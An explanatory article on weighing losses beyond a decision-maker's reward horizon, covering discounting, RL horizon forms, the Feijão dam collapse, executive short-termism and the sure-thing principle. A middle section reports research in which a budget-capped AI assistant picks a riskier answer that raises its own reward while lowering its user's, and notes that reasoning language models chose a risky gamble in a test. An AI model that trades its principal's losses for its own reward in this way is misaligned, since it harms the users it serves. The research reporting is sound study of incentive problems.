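# Expected value and risks beyond a decision-maker's reward horizon

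## Expected value, discounting and the reward horizon

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Decision theorists and economists use it to compare choices with uncertain results. The rule does not refer to dates, so a loss in forty years enters the sum in the same way as a loss tomorrow. But a decision-maker may stop being rewarded or penalised for a choice before all its results occur, as when a minister leaves office, a manager changes jobs or a company sells its mine. A decision-maker's reward horizon is the time after which nothing that happens changes its own reward or penalty, and a later loss is a possible harm that would occur after that time. Decision theorists, economists and ethicists all study whether it can be rational to give such a loss less weight, and on what grounds.

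One example is Dam B-1 at the Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine in Brazil, which held tailings, the wet waste left after ore processing. According to the case history *Feijão Dam B-1 (Brazil, 2019)*, builders raised the dam in ten stages between 1976 and 2013 by the upstream method, in which each new dike stands on the waste behind the previous one. This is generally the cheapest and least stable of the three usual methods. Ferteco, which developed the mine, owned the dam until the mining company Vale acquired Ferteco in 2001. The mine stopped adding tailings to the dam in 2016. On 25 January 2019, about 43 years after the first stage, the dam collapsed in less than ten seconds, and the mud killed 272 people, 258 of them workers.

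The dam is relevant here because it combined an early saving, a risk of a very large loss decades later, and an owner who may have sold it by then. None of this shows that anybody in the 1970s weighed a cheap dam against later deaths. The Chemical Engineer reported in *Several factors led to fatal Brazil dam collapse, reports expert panel* that the engineers who investigated the collapse did not assess corporate or personal responsibility.

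### Plan A and Plan B

A numerical example with the same features is easier to work with than the dam example. A planner whose rewards stop in year 10 has two options. Plan A yields 10 now and carries a 2 per cent chance of a loss of 1,000 in year 40. Plan B yields 8 now and carries no such risk. The numbers are units of value, not money, because money earns interest and a given sum benefits the rich less than the poor, which would complicate the comparison.

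The philosopher Derek Parfit used a similar pair of options in his essay *The Further Future*. A community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The "Risky Policy" gives a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but brings some risks afterwards. The community chooses it, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit was mainly interested in the fact that the choice of policy also affects which people will later be born, a complication that the example of Plan A and Plan B omits.

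Counted in full, Plan A's expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so its expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, compared with 8 for Plan B. The −10 is an average of two possible results, a 98 per cent chance of 10 and a 2 per cent chance of −990. A planner who picks Plan A will therefore probably find, forty years on, that everything went well. This does not justify the choice, because the calculation that gave −10 already included the 98 per cent chance of a good outcome.

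*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the economic literature from a philosopher's point of view, states the usual criterion that one course of action is better than another, judged beforehand, when its expected value is higher. Greaves takes the position of a benevolent social planner, who counts the well-being of everyone alive at each time. A planner who counts only its own rewards can use the same arithmetic but gets a different answer. With a cut-off at year 10, Plan A is worth 10 and Plan B is worth 8. The sum no longer includes the loss of 1,000, although that loss is as large and as likely as before.

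### The discounted sum

Many decision-makers neither count later outcomes in full nor drop them at a fixed date. They give each outcome a weight that shrinks with delay. The standard way to do this is to multiply by the same factor for every year of waiting:

V = E[r₀] + γ·E[r₁] + γ²·E[r₂] + … + γᵀ·E[r_T]

or, more briefly, V = Σ γᵗ·E[rₜ] for t from 0 to T. Here rₜ is the reward in year t (a negative number if it is a loss), E[rₜ] is its expected value, and T is the last year in which any reward or penalty reaches the decision-maker, in other words the reward horizon. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward next year has nine tenths of the weight of a reward now, and a reward in two years has 0.81 of it.

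Economists usually express this shrinkage as an annual percentage called the discount rate. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) trace the formula to a 1937 article by Paul Samuelson and write the factor as 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the rate. A rate of 5 per cent corresponds to a factor of about 0.952. Greaves works in continuous time, where the conversion differs slightly.

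Suppose instead that the planner's rewards continue past year 10 but are discounted. Plan A is then worth 10 − 20γ⁴⁰, because the expected loss of 20 is discounted over forty years. Plan B is still worth 8. The plans are worth the same when γ⁴⁰ = 0.1, which gives a discount factor of about 0.944 and a discount rate of about 5.9 per cent a year (5.8 on Greaves's continuous definition). Plan A is worth more only if the rate is higher than that.

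| How the planner counts year 40 | Weight on the loss | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 1 | −10 | 8 |
| Discounted at 2% a year | 0.45 | 0.9 | 8 |
| Discounted at 5% a year | 0.14 | 7.2 | 8 |
| Discounted at 5.9% a year | 0.10 | 8 | 8 |
| Discounted at 7% a year | 0.07 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Cut off at year 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Discounting compounds, so even a modest annual rate greatly reduces the weight given to effects forty years away. Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, an effect next year counts for more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years.

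The meaning of a discount rate depends on the reason for discounting. Frederick and his co-authors use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including doubt about whether it will occur, and "time preference" for a preference for having the same benefit sooner. Pure time preference, in the strict sense, gives an outcome less weight only because it is later, regardless of its probability or the wealth of the people it affects. Greaves lists five well-known proposals from economists and governments for discounting public projects. Their rates of pure time preference run from 0 to 2 per cent a year, and their overall rates are higher, mainly because they also allow for later people being richer. At 2 per cent, Plan A is worth 0.9. Pure time preference at these rates is therefore far too weak to make Plan A the better choice, whereas a cut-off at year 10 does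 make it the better choice.

The same sum is the usual objective in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes how the choice of γ gives such a program an "effective horizon" and leads it to neglect rewards far beyond that point. A common measure of this horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. For a factor of 0.944 it is about 18 years, so year 40 is well past it, although a reward in that year still has a tenth of the weight of an immediate one. The paper also gives reasons for choosing γ that are unrelated to the value of later outcomes. A factor below 1 makes the mathematics of learning converge, its size affects how stable the learning is, and some researchers tune it for the best results. γ can also represent the chance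 that the process continues for another step. A low discount factor alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone has judged the future to matter less.

### Three limits in time

People use the word "horizon" for at least three limits, which can fall at quite different dates. The reward horizon is the point at which the decision-maker's own rewards and penalties stop. The planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it computes a plan. The third limit is how long it can observe and affect what it started. In the formula, the reward horizon determines which years count toward the objective, and the planning horizon determines how many of those years the planner adds up. The third limit has no symbol, but it affects the expected rewards, because a planner that can still intervene in year 30 may be able to prevent or reduce a loss in year 40.

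A much-quoted speech on climate change, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (Carney, 2015), shows how easily the first two can be confused. Speaking to insurers at Lloyd's of London as governor of the Bank of England, Carney put the horizon of monetary policy at two to three years and that of financial stability at about a decade. He said that the catastrophic effects of climate change would fall beyond "the traditional horizons of most actors". Those figures describe how far ahead an authority looks under its mandate, so they are planning horizons. In the same passage, Carney said that the present generation has no direct incentive to fix a cost that future generations will bear, which is a claim about rewards. The two problems need different remedies, because a central bank could extend its forecasts to fifty years without giving its staff a greater stake in what happens in year fifty.

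The limit on observation and control was decisive at Córrego do Feijão. Vale had a great deal to lose and monitored the dam extensively, but it got no warning in time to act. It still owned the dam in 2019, so the collapse fell inside its reward horizon, and courts froze about $3 billion of its assets. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) lists survey markers along the crest, instruments for measuring movement and water pressure inside the dam, and ground-based radar aimed at its face. None of them detected any significant change before the failure, and drone video from seven days earlier showed no sign of distress. The water level in the dam remained high, and engineers had begun installing deep drains in early 2018, but they stopped after an incident at the fifteenth.

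How far ahead a decision-maker forecasts or plans can differ from how long its rewards last. A company that sells its dam in year 10 may have an excellent hundred-year stability forecast but no stake in whether it comes true. An owner who remains liable for fifty years may budget for only five at a time. The planner in the example is like the seller, because it knows about year 40, including the 2 per cent figure, but its rewards stop in year 10.

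### Reasons for giving a later loss less weight

Someone who prefers Plan A might give any of six reasons for disregarding the loss in year 40. People often combine these reasons in one sentence, but they affect different parts of the calculation.

- Nobody will penalise me for it. This is a fact about the decision-maker's rewards, and it leaves the harm as large and as likely as it was.
- I cannot change it. If a loss has the same probability and the same cost under every option, it cancels out of the comparison. The loss under Plan A does not cancel, because the planner can avoid it by choosing Plan B.
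- I could not correct it once it had started. That may be true, but it seems to argue for more care at the moment of choice, when the planner can still do something.
- It may never happen. The 2 per cent already covers this. A planner who counts the loss as 20 instead of 1,000, and then shrinks the 20 because the loss is uncertain, has counted one doubt twice, unless the 2 per cent left something out.
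- I cannot foresee it. Here the difficulty is with the figure of 2 per cent, which may be too low as well as too high.
- It is later. Once the other reasons are out of the way, what remains is pure time preference.

Parfit gave an example that bears on the last of these. A man leaves a trap on his land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old child. The child did not exist when the man left the trap, but Parfit thought he was clearly to blame anyway. Most readers will probably agree, though the case involves one identifiable wrong by one person and does not settle how a government should weigh small risks over centuries.

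The result of a calculation doesn't show why the loss was given less weight. Plan A overtakes Plan B if the weight on the loss falls below a tenth, which could result from forty years of discounting at 6 per cent or from a belief that the true chance of the loss is under 0.2 per cent. Parfit objected to discount rates largely on this ground. He argued that a single rate representing several different reasons misstates what people believe and continues to apply after those reasons no longer hold. He imagined a policy that may cause genetic deformities and a plan to compensate each victim. A government can cover compensation due in twenty years by investing a smaller sum today, so later cases cost less to provide for. If it turns out that nobody will pay compensation, perhaps because doctors cannot tell which deformities the policy caused, that reason for being less concerned about later cases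 disappears. A discount rate adopted for that reason would still give deformities less weight the later they occurred. Parfit concluded that the reasons "need to be judged separately, on their merits".

### Two senses of "rational"

A planner whose rewards stop in year 10 gets 10 from Plan A and 8 from Plan B. If its objective is its own reward, Plan A is the rational choice, and better arithmetic or forecasts would not change that. "Rational" here means choosing well by one's own objective. In another sense of the word, the objective itself must also be justifiable, and one that gives zero weight to somebody else's loss of 1,000 needs a justification that the calculation cannot provide.

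Arguments about discounting often switch between the two senses. Many people care less about the distant future, and some writers infer that a democratic government ought to discount it on their behalf. Parfit replied that this argument addresses whether a government should override the majority, not whether the majority is justified in caring less. A majority might want to wage an aggressive war and care nothing for the innocent foreigners it would kill, but this would not show that those deaths did not matter.

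Frederick and colleagues recount that Samuelson also disavowed any connection between the utility in his formula and welfare, and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that individuals maximise a discounted sum of utility. Economists nevertheless soon adopted the formula both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. A planner can apply it correctly and still have an objective that nobody else has reason to accept.

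Suppose instead that the planner will still be accountable in year 40 but adds up only the first ten years because it never looks further. It also chooses Plan A, but this is a mistake by its own standard, since it will bear the expected loss of 20 itself. A longer forecast would correct this mistake, whereas a planner whose rewards stop in year 10 could read the same forecast and still choose Plan A.

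## How a reward horizon removes later losses from the calculation

A planner whose rewards stop in year 10 gives a loss in year 40 zero weight. A horizon can also move forward with the decision-maker, fade out gradually or lengthen with age, and its form determines whether the loss in year 40 ever enters the calculation. Even a loss inside the horizon can be only partly counted, because a decision-maker cannot lose more than it has.

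### Forms of horizon

Researchers in reinforcement learning, who call the decision-maker an agent, have defined these forms exactly. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) let the weight on a reward depend on both when the reward arrives and when the agent decides, because an agent may weigh the same future year differently as it gets older.

Under a fixed lifetime, rewards before a set date have a weight of 1 and later rewards have a weight of 0. The planner in the first section has a fixed lifetime, so it never counts the loss in year 40, even as that year approaches.

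A constant moving window gives full weight to the next H steps and none to anything later. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way. A planner with a ten-year window counts years 0 to 9 when it chooses between Plan A and Plan B, so it also ignores the loss and picks Plan A. In year 31, its window covers years 31 to 40 and it gives the loss full weight, but by then it can no longer choose Plan B.

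Under geometric discounting, which the first section used for the discounted sum, no year's weight is ever exactly zero, so how far the agent looks ahead depends partly on how the horizon is defined. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the delay beyond which half of the total weight lies. For a factor of 0.944, at which Plan A and Plan B are worth the same, that is about 12 years. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does not fix the share of the weight that may lie beyond the horizon. If the share is a tenth, the same factor gives a horizon of 40 years. Under either definition, the horizon stays the same length as the agent ages. Hutter notes that for every such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

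Hutter also studied weights that produce a horizon growing with age. If the weight on step k is 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the remaining weight always lies within the next k steps, so an agent of age 10 looks about 10 steps ahead and an agent of age 40 looks about 40 ahead. Hutter's earlier article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives two reasons for finding this attractive: nobody has to fix a time scale in advance, and people seem to behave similarly, rarely planning at age k for more than about the next k years. With these weights, the choice in the numerical example depends on the planner's age. For a planner aged 10, a loss forty years away counts about 0.04 times as much as an immediate one, and Plan A is worth 9.1. For a planner aged 40, it counts about 0.25 times as much and Plan A is worth only 4.9, so the older planner chooses Plan B.

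### Time consistency

A decision-maker is time-consistent if it still prefers its plan when the time comes to carry it out, provided it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter call a set of weights time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the plan that is best by today's weights is also best by the weights the decision-maker will use later.

An agent's ranking of plans stays the same over time only if the weights it later gives to rewards at each date are a constant multiple of the original weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Any other change alters the ratio between the weights for some two dates, so there are rewards at those dates that the agent ranks one way now and the other way later.

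A fixed lifetime passes this test because its weights are tied to calendar dates and do not change. Weights that produce a horizon growing with age pass for the same reason, although a growing horizon may sound like a change of mind. A planner aged 10 already compares ages 40 and 80 the same way it will at 40. Geometric weights depend only on delay, but they also pass because each passing year multiplies them all by the same number. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other weights based only on delay have this property, and Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from their theorem.

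| Form of horizon | Weight on year 40, seen from year 0 | Weight on year 40, seen from year 31 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, ending in year 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Moving window of ten years | 0 | 1 | No |
| Geometric, factor 0.944 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Growing with age, planner aged 10 in year 0 | 0.04 | 0.68 | Yes |

The weights in the table are relative to a reward in the planner's current year. All four rise or stay level as year 40 approaches, so a rising weight alone does not show inconsistency. The planner with the moving window is inconsistent because the loss goes from counting for nothing to counting in full while nearer years keep the weight they had. In year 0 it would give up nothing for a guarantee against the loss, but in year 31 it would give up as much as 20 for the same guarantee and would wish it had chosen differently.

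People often show a milder version of this. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + κ times the delay, produces this reversal. If κ is 0.2 a day, the $110 is initially worth 15.3 and the $100 is worth 14.3, so people prefer the $110. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 92 and the $100 is worth 100, so they prefer the $100.

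Time consistency guarantees that a decision-maker will not work against its own earlier plans, but it does not restrict what those plans leave out. The planner with a fixed lifetime never changes its mind about the loss in year 40 because it never gives that loss any weight.

### A reward postponed forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent with a moving window keeps waiting for a larger reward and never collects one. At each step the agent can move up and collect a reward once, or move right and wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, growing without ever reaching 1. The window is two steps long, so the agent counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores everything afterwards.

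At the first step, the agent can have 1/2 now or 2/3 by waiting one step, so it waits, intending to collect at the second step. At the second step, it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 by waiting one more step, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step. The agent always plans to collect the reward but never does, so it earns nothing.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a geometric discounter also waits at first, because 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 is more than 1/2. It waits at the second step too, since 0.9 × 3/4 is slightly more than 2/3. At the third step, it takes the 0.75 available now, because the 0.8 available a step later is worth only 0.72 to it. Any other factor between 0 and 1 would also make it stop at some point, because the reward grows by a smaller proportion each step while the discount for waiting a step stays the same.

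An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game, and look for a strategy that no player would want to depart from. One such strategy is to collect the reward at any even-numbered step. At the second step, the agent knows that if it waits, its successor at the third step will also wait, pushing the reward outside the window, so it takes 2/3. Collecting at odd-numbered steps is also such a strategy, but it yields only 1/2, and the theory does not require the players to choose the better one.

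A long horizon does not fully solve the problem either. An agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting would wait until its last step, which works well if the lifetime is finite, but if its lifetime is infinite, it waits forever. In the section "Immortal agents are lazy" of the 2003 article, Hutter makes the same point with an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. If it lives for 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If it lives forever, it never stops working, because it can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more.

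The practical effect depends on the environment. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing programs with fixed search depths rarely get into serious trouble, presumably because few games offer a reward that keeps improving with delay. They also prove that an agent loses little if its weights change only slightly from step to step, so cutting off a consistent set of weights does little damage if the cut comes late enough. A cut in year 10 is too early for that result to help a planner considering a loss in year 40.

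### A cap on the size of the loss

A decision-maker that is still present in year 40 may not bear the whole loss. If it has assets of 100 and the loss is 1,000, it can lose only 100. Its expected loss under Plan A is then 0.02 × 100 = 2, so Plan A is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to it, the same as Plan B. A cap of 100 therefore has the same effect on this choice as forty years of discounting at 5.9 per cent. With assets of less than 100, the decision-maker prefers Plan A even without discounting.

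Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) formally model such a cap in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. The agent starts with a budget b, and each reward or loss R changes it. If a loss would take the budget to zero or below, the budget becomes zero, the process ends and the agent receives nothing more. The agent therefore experiences a reward of max(−b, R), which is the true reward R with losses capped at the size of the budget.

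The main example is an AI assistant helping a user with limited patience. The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed "extreme" answer. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left.

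| Action | Possible results | True expected reward | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The cap turns both −20 and −100 into −10. Because both losses now count the same, only their probabilities matter, and the extreme answer fails half as often as the moderate one. The assistant therefore chooses the extreme answer, although that answer's true expected reward is lower. The cap omits 90 of the possible loss of 100. At a 5 per cent probability, this raises the extreme answer's calculated expected reward by 4.5, from its true value of 4.5 to 9.

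The cap still matters at budgets well above 10. With one round left, the moderate answer is better only when the budget exceeds 50. Below that, the assistant would make the same choice even if the worst outcome were ten times worse, so larger penalties are a weak remedy here.

### When the cap leads to risk and when to caution

If more rounds remain, an agent that runs out of budget also loses everything it could have earned in them. In the model, the value of an action is the capped reward in the present round plus the expected value of the later rounds, which the agent receives only if it survives. The capped reward favours gambling, while the value of later rounds favours safety. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved four results about which effect is stronger.

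- If the budget is large enough, the agent simply takes the action with the highest expected reward. A budget equal to the largest possible loss multiplied by the number of remaining rounds is sufficient, so the amount needed falls as the end approaches.
- If the budget is small and the end is near, the agent takes the action with the best upside, meaning its possible gains multiplied by their probabilities, and ignores how bad the losses are. The condition is that the advantage in upside must exceed what the agent risks losing in later rounds, plus its remaining budget. In the last round, with almost no budget left, both of these quantities are close to zero.
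- If the budget is small and many rounds remain, the agent takes the action most likely to get it through the next round, even if another action has a higher expected reward. One action must be safer than the rest by a minimum margin, and this margin shrinks as the future becomes more valuable.
- A similar result holds for surviving all the remaining rounds. The safest action wins if its advantage in survival probability, multiplied by the budget, is at least as large as the extra return that a riskier action offers to an agent that survives.

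Caution therefore comes from a long horizon combined with a small budget. One summary sentence in the paper also attributes caution to large budgets, but according to the first result, a large budget makes the agent indifferent to risk. The claim that a longer horizon makes the agent more cautious also assumes that the value of the remaining rounds grows faster than the difference between starting them with the best budget and starting them with the worst. The paper supports this assumption informally but does not prove it. It is plausible if an agent can escape from a low budget in a few rounds.

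In the assistant example, a patient agent with little satisfaction to draw on asks harmless questions until it can survive a bad answer. It stops giving the risky answer only when its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds, so a moderately longer horizon might not change its behavior.

All of this assumes that the agent has a single resource, knows every probability and payoff, and calculates perfectly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues list these as limitations and add that a budget reaching zero does not represent every kind of failure. The assumption about knowledge seems the most important for losses decades away, because an agent that cannot estimate how close it is to ruin cannot switch from caution to gambling at the point given by the theorems.

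### Managers near the end of their tenure

Company executives provide a natural test of how a fixed reward horizon affects decisions, because research spending reduces this year's profit and may pay off only after the executive has left. An executive whose bonus depends on profit would therefore be expected to cut research spending towards the end of their time in office. Dechow and Sloan carried out the best-known test of this prediction in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (1991). *Executive Compensation and Horizon Incentives* (2012), a later presentation of the same research, reports that in industries with substantial research and development, chief executives spent less on it in their final years in office. The reductions were smaller when executives owned shares.

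Two further findings support the incentive explanation. The cuts were not associated with poor company performance, so the companies were apparently not just short of money. The cuts also did not extend to investments whose cost accountants spread over several years. Cutting these does little for this year's profit, so an executive trying to improve final bonuses would have less reason to do it.

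The same reasoning has also produced a failed prediction. *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* starts from evidence that executives have little time left in their jobs compared with the time many investments take to pay off, that bonuses based on accounting profit are an important part of their pay, and that they respond to such bonuses in predictable ways. It predicts that executives will invest less in their last years, but finds that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest then. The two studies cannot both describe executives in general. Boards can see research budgets and can object to a cut or change the executive's pay, so executives may have an incentive to cut research without acting on it.

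More recent work looks at when pay arrives, which is closer to the definition of a reward horizon than when the executive leaves. In *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013) measured how much of a chief executive's equity would vest, or become theirs to sell, in the coming year. They found that more vesting was associated with cuts in investment. Companies had granted this equity several years earlier, so current investment opportunities are unlikely to have determined the vesting dates. Their evidence is therefore stronger than a comparison of executives' early and late years, during which the company's age and condition also change.

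A fixed end date may still be better than an uncertain one. The magazine strategy+business reported a study in which chief executives on fixed-term contracts invested much more at the start of their terms, and those whom the board could dismiss at any time invested much less throughout. This is roughly what one would expect from the forms of horizon. An executive with a guaranteed term can count on the early years, while one who may leave in any year has a reason to discount all of them, much as a geometric discounter does.

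Boards may not want to eliminate the problem. In the model of *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism*, the best contract defers pay, and the deferred incentives vest faster as the manager's tenure goes on. Pay therefore becomes very sensitive to short-term results near the end, and managers manipulate performance more in their last years. The board accepts some manipulation in order to motivate effort. The article also cites a 2005 survey in which 78 per cent of US executives were willing to sacrifice long-term value to beat market expectations. This suggests that short-term pressure is common, but the survey covers executives at every stage of their careers, so it provides little evidence about horizons in particular.

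### Injurers who cannot pay, and central banks

The cap on losses has a counterpart in law. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm it may cause cannot pay full damages, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to take care or to avoid dangerous activities.

Suppose that the owner of Plan A has assets of 100 and could remove the risk at a cost of 5. Removing it would prevent an expected loss of 20 but save the owner only 2, so the owner leaves the risk in place. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be 200, but the owner would still save only 2. The gap between the expected loss and the owner's saving is therefore widest for the largest disasters. Criminal penalties and damage to reputation can reduce this gap, because they affect people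 in ways that a claim on a company's assets cannot.

An owner can therefore escape the same loss by selling the mine in year 10, before the loss occurs, or by keeping it until year 40 and going bankrupt because the loss exceeds its assets. An owner can easily combine the two by transferring a risky site to a subsidiary with little capital.

Central banks are closer to the moving window, because they expect to outlast the planning horizons in Carney's speech. A ten-year window will eventually include a climate loss in 2060, but only from 2051, when the emissions that caused it are already in the atmosphere. Carney warned of this delay, saying that by the time financial authorities see climate change as a central threat to stability, the chance to prevent the damage may have passed. Individual governors leave office on a fixed date. A central bank and its current governor may both ignore the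 2060 loss today, but only the bank will have to deal with it later.

### Optimal for the agent, costly for the principal

In all these cases the decision-maker may be calculating correctly, but the losses fall on someone else. Often that is a principal, meaning someone the decision-maker acts for, such as a manager's shareholders or the assistant's user. The people living below a dam never appointed its owner to act for them, so it is harder for them to change the owner's incentives.

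Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the conflict can arise even when the principal and the agent assign the same value to every outcome. In their model, the two differ only in that the principal must bear the part of a loss that exceeds the agent's budget. When the assistant switches from the moderate to the extreme answer, its expected reward rises by 1 and the principal's falls by 2.5. Compared with Plan B, Plan A gains 2 for the planner with a cut-off at year 10 and lowers the expected value for everyone together by 18.

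A coin game from the same paper shows the conflict over several rounds. The player starts with $1 and in each of three rounds chooses between a safe coin, which always pays $1, and a risky coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the money runs out. If the player does not have to pay debts, the best strategy begins with the risky coin and leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the best strategy that begins with the safe coin. For someone who had to cover the player's debts, the first strategy would yield only $1.25 on average, while choosing the safe coin three times would leave $4 for certain. Over ten rounds, staying in the game is valuable enough that the player should begin with the safe coin.

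More careful calculation can make matters worse for the principal. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the three-round game to three language models trained to reason at length, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. All three chose the risky coin when told to take as much time as they needed, and the safe coin when told to answer quickly. Two models without such training chose the safe coin. They acknowledge that the test was informal, and the instructions did not state that the player would be free of debts. In its answer, Claude counted losing as −$9, so its choice does not show that it relied on the cap. Gemini and o3 counted losing as zero in their answers and correctly calculated that the risky coin was better for the player.

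## Risks that the choice cannot change

A background risk has the same probability and cost whichever option a planner chooses, so even a planner who counts every later loss in full can leave it out of the calculation without changing its choice. Suppose the 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 in year 40 comes from an old dam further up the valley, which neither plan affects. Plan A is then worth 10 − 20 = −10 and Plan B is worth 8 − 20 = −12. Plan A is worth 2 more than Plan B, as it would be without the old dam.

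The size of the shared loss does not affect the comparison. If S is the expected background loss, Plan A's lead is (10 − S) − (8 − S) = 2 for any S, so the planner does not need to estimate S. This saves a lot of work, because the shared risks include wars, epidemics and other events whose probabilities are very hard to estimate.

The old dam makes both plans worse by 20, even though this loss cancels when they are compared. It is a background risk only relative to a particular list of options. Suppose a Plan C yields 3 now and makes the old dam safe. Plan C is worth 3, far more than the other two plans, which are worth −10 and −12. A planner who stopped thinking about the old dam because it affected the first two plans equally might never consider Plan C.

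### The sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general reason for ignoring what options have in common. Pearl, in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016), retells the story Savage used to introduce the principle in 1954. A businessman is thinking of buying a property and considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. Savage concluded that he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. In general, someone who would prefer an option if an event happened, and also if it didn't, should prefer that option without knowing whether the event will happen.

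The planner can reason the same way about the old dam. If the dam fails, Plan A gives −990 and Plan B gives −992. If it holds, Plan A gives 10 and Plan B gives 8. Plan A is better in both cases, so the planner can choose it without knowing how likely the dam is to fail.

Savage thought this version too loose to be an axiom, because it refers to what a person knows. Under his formal axiom, if two options have the same result unless some event occurs, replacing that result with any other in both options must not change which one the person prefers. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in an article also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, prove that this axiom is equivalent to a precise form of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning, provided that the person can rank all the options consistently. Savage had proved only that the axiom implies the case-by-case rule. The equivalence adds the converse,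 so anyone who ranks options consistently and accepts the rule must also ignore shared results.

The same reasoning does not work in the original example, where only Plan A carries the risk. Plan A's expected value is 18 lower, but someone who applied the reasoning carelessly would argue that the loss will either occur or not, and that Plan A is better by 2 in each case.

| Option | Value if the loss occurs | Value if it does not | Chance of the loss | Expected value |
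|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | −990 | 10 | 2% | −10 |
| Plan B, with the risk shared | −992 | 8 | 2% | −12 |
| Plan B, as in the original example | −992 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The mistake is to compare the plans within each case when the choice of plan affects which case occurs. Pearl credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with an example. Suppose the election is for mayor, buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances, and the businessman expects a Democratic mayor to be a disaster for the city whether or not he buys. Buying is a good deal whoever wins, but buying before the election is a terrible deal because it makes the disaster more likely.

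Jeffrey therefore limited the principle to events that are independent of the options. Pearl considers this too strict and excludes only events that the choice itself makes more or less likely. For example, towns in earthquake zones may be poorer and so more likely to choose cheap dams. Earthquakes would then be more common in towns with cheap dams, but choosing a different dam would not prevent any. Under Pearl's version, a town can treat the chance of an earthquake as the same for every design. Jeffrey did not accept this distinction, because his theory treats a choice as evidence about the world like any other event. The dispute matters little here, since a town that already knows its geology learns nothing about earthquakes from its choice of dam.

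### Mintz-Woo's principle

An event can also make the choice irrelevant from then on. Suppose everyone leaves the valley for good in year 20, for a reason unrelated to either plan. A dam failure in year 40 would then harm nobody, and the rest of the valley's future would be the same under both plans. Mintz-Woo (2019) argues in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* that planners may use a discount rate to account for such events.

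The argument applies to simplified models, such as those that economists use for climate policy, which combine a basic physical model of the climate with equations for the economy. These models leave out many events that could make a policy irrelevant. According to Mintz-Woo's principle, a planner may discount whatever would follow such an event, by the event's probability, if two conditions hold:

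- The event is exogenous to the model, meaning that its causes lie outside the model and its probability does not depend on anything in it, including the chosen policy.
- If the event occurs, everything afterwards has the same value whichever policy the planner chose.

Mintz-Woo's main example is human extinction from a cause unrelated to climate. Once it has happened, earlier climate policy makes no further difference. This holds even if a world without people has nonzero value, as long as that value is the same under every policy.

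The proof uses only the definition of expected value:

1. Take a single period, such as one year. The expected value of a policy in that year is the sum of pᵢuᵢ over all the possible events, where pᵢ is the probability of event i and uᵢ is its value.
2. Put the events that meet both conditions first, and call their number j. The expected value is then the sum of pᵢuᵢ over the first j events plus the sum over the rest.
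3. Write this out for two policies, with expected values V₁ and V₂. The remaining events may differ between them in number, probability and value.
4. For each of the first j events, pᵢ is the same under both policies because the event is exogenous, and uᵢ is the same because the policy makes no difference after it. Each product pᵢuᵢ is therefore also the same, whether it is positive or negative.
5. These products cancel in V₁ − V₂, so the planner can compare the policies by the remaining events alone.

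The remaining events have a combined probability below 1. If the model treats them as certain, the planner has to scale them down by a discount factor equal to the chance that none of the first j events has happened.

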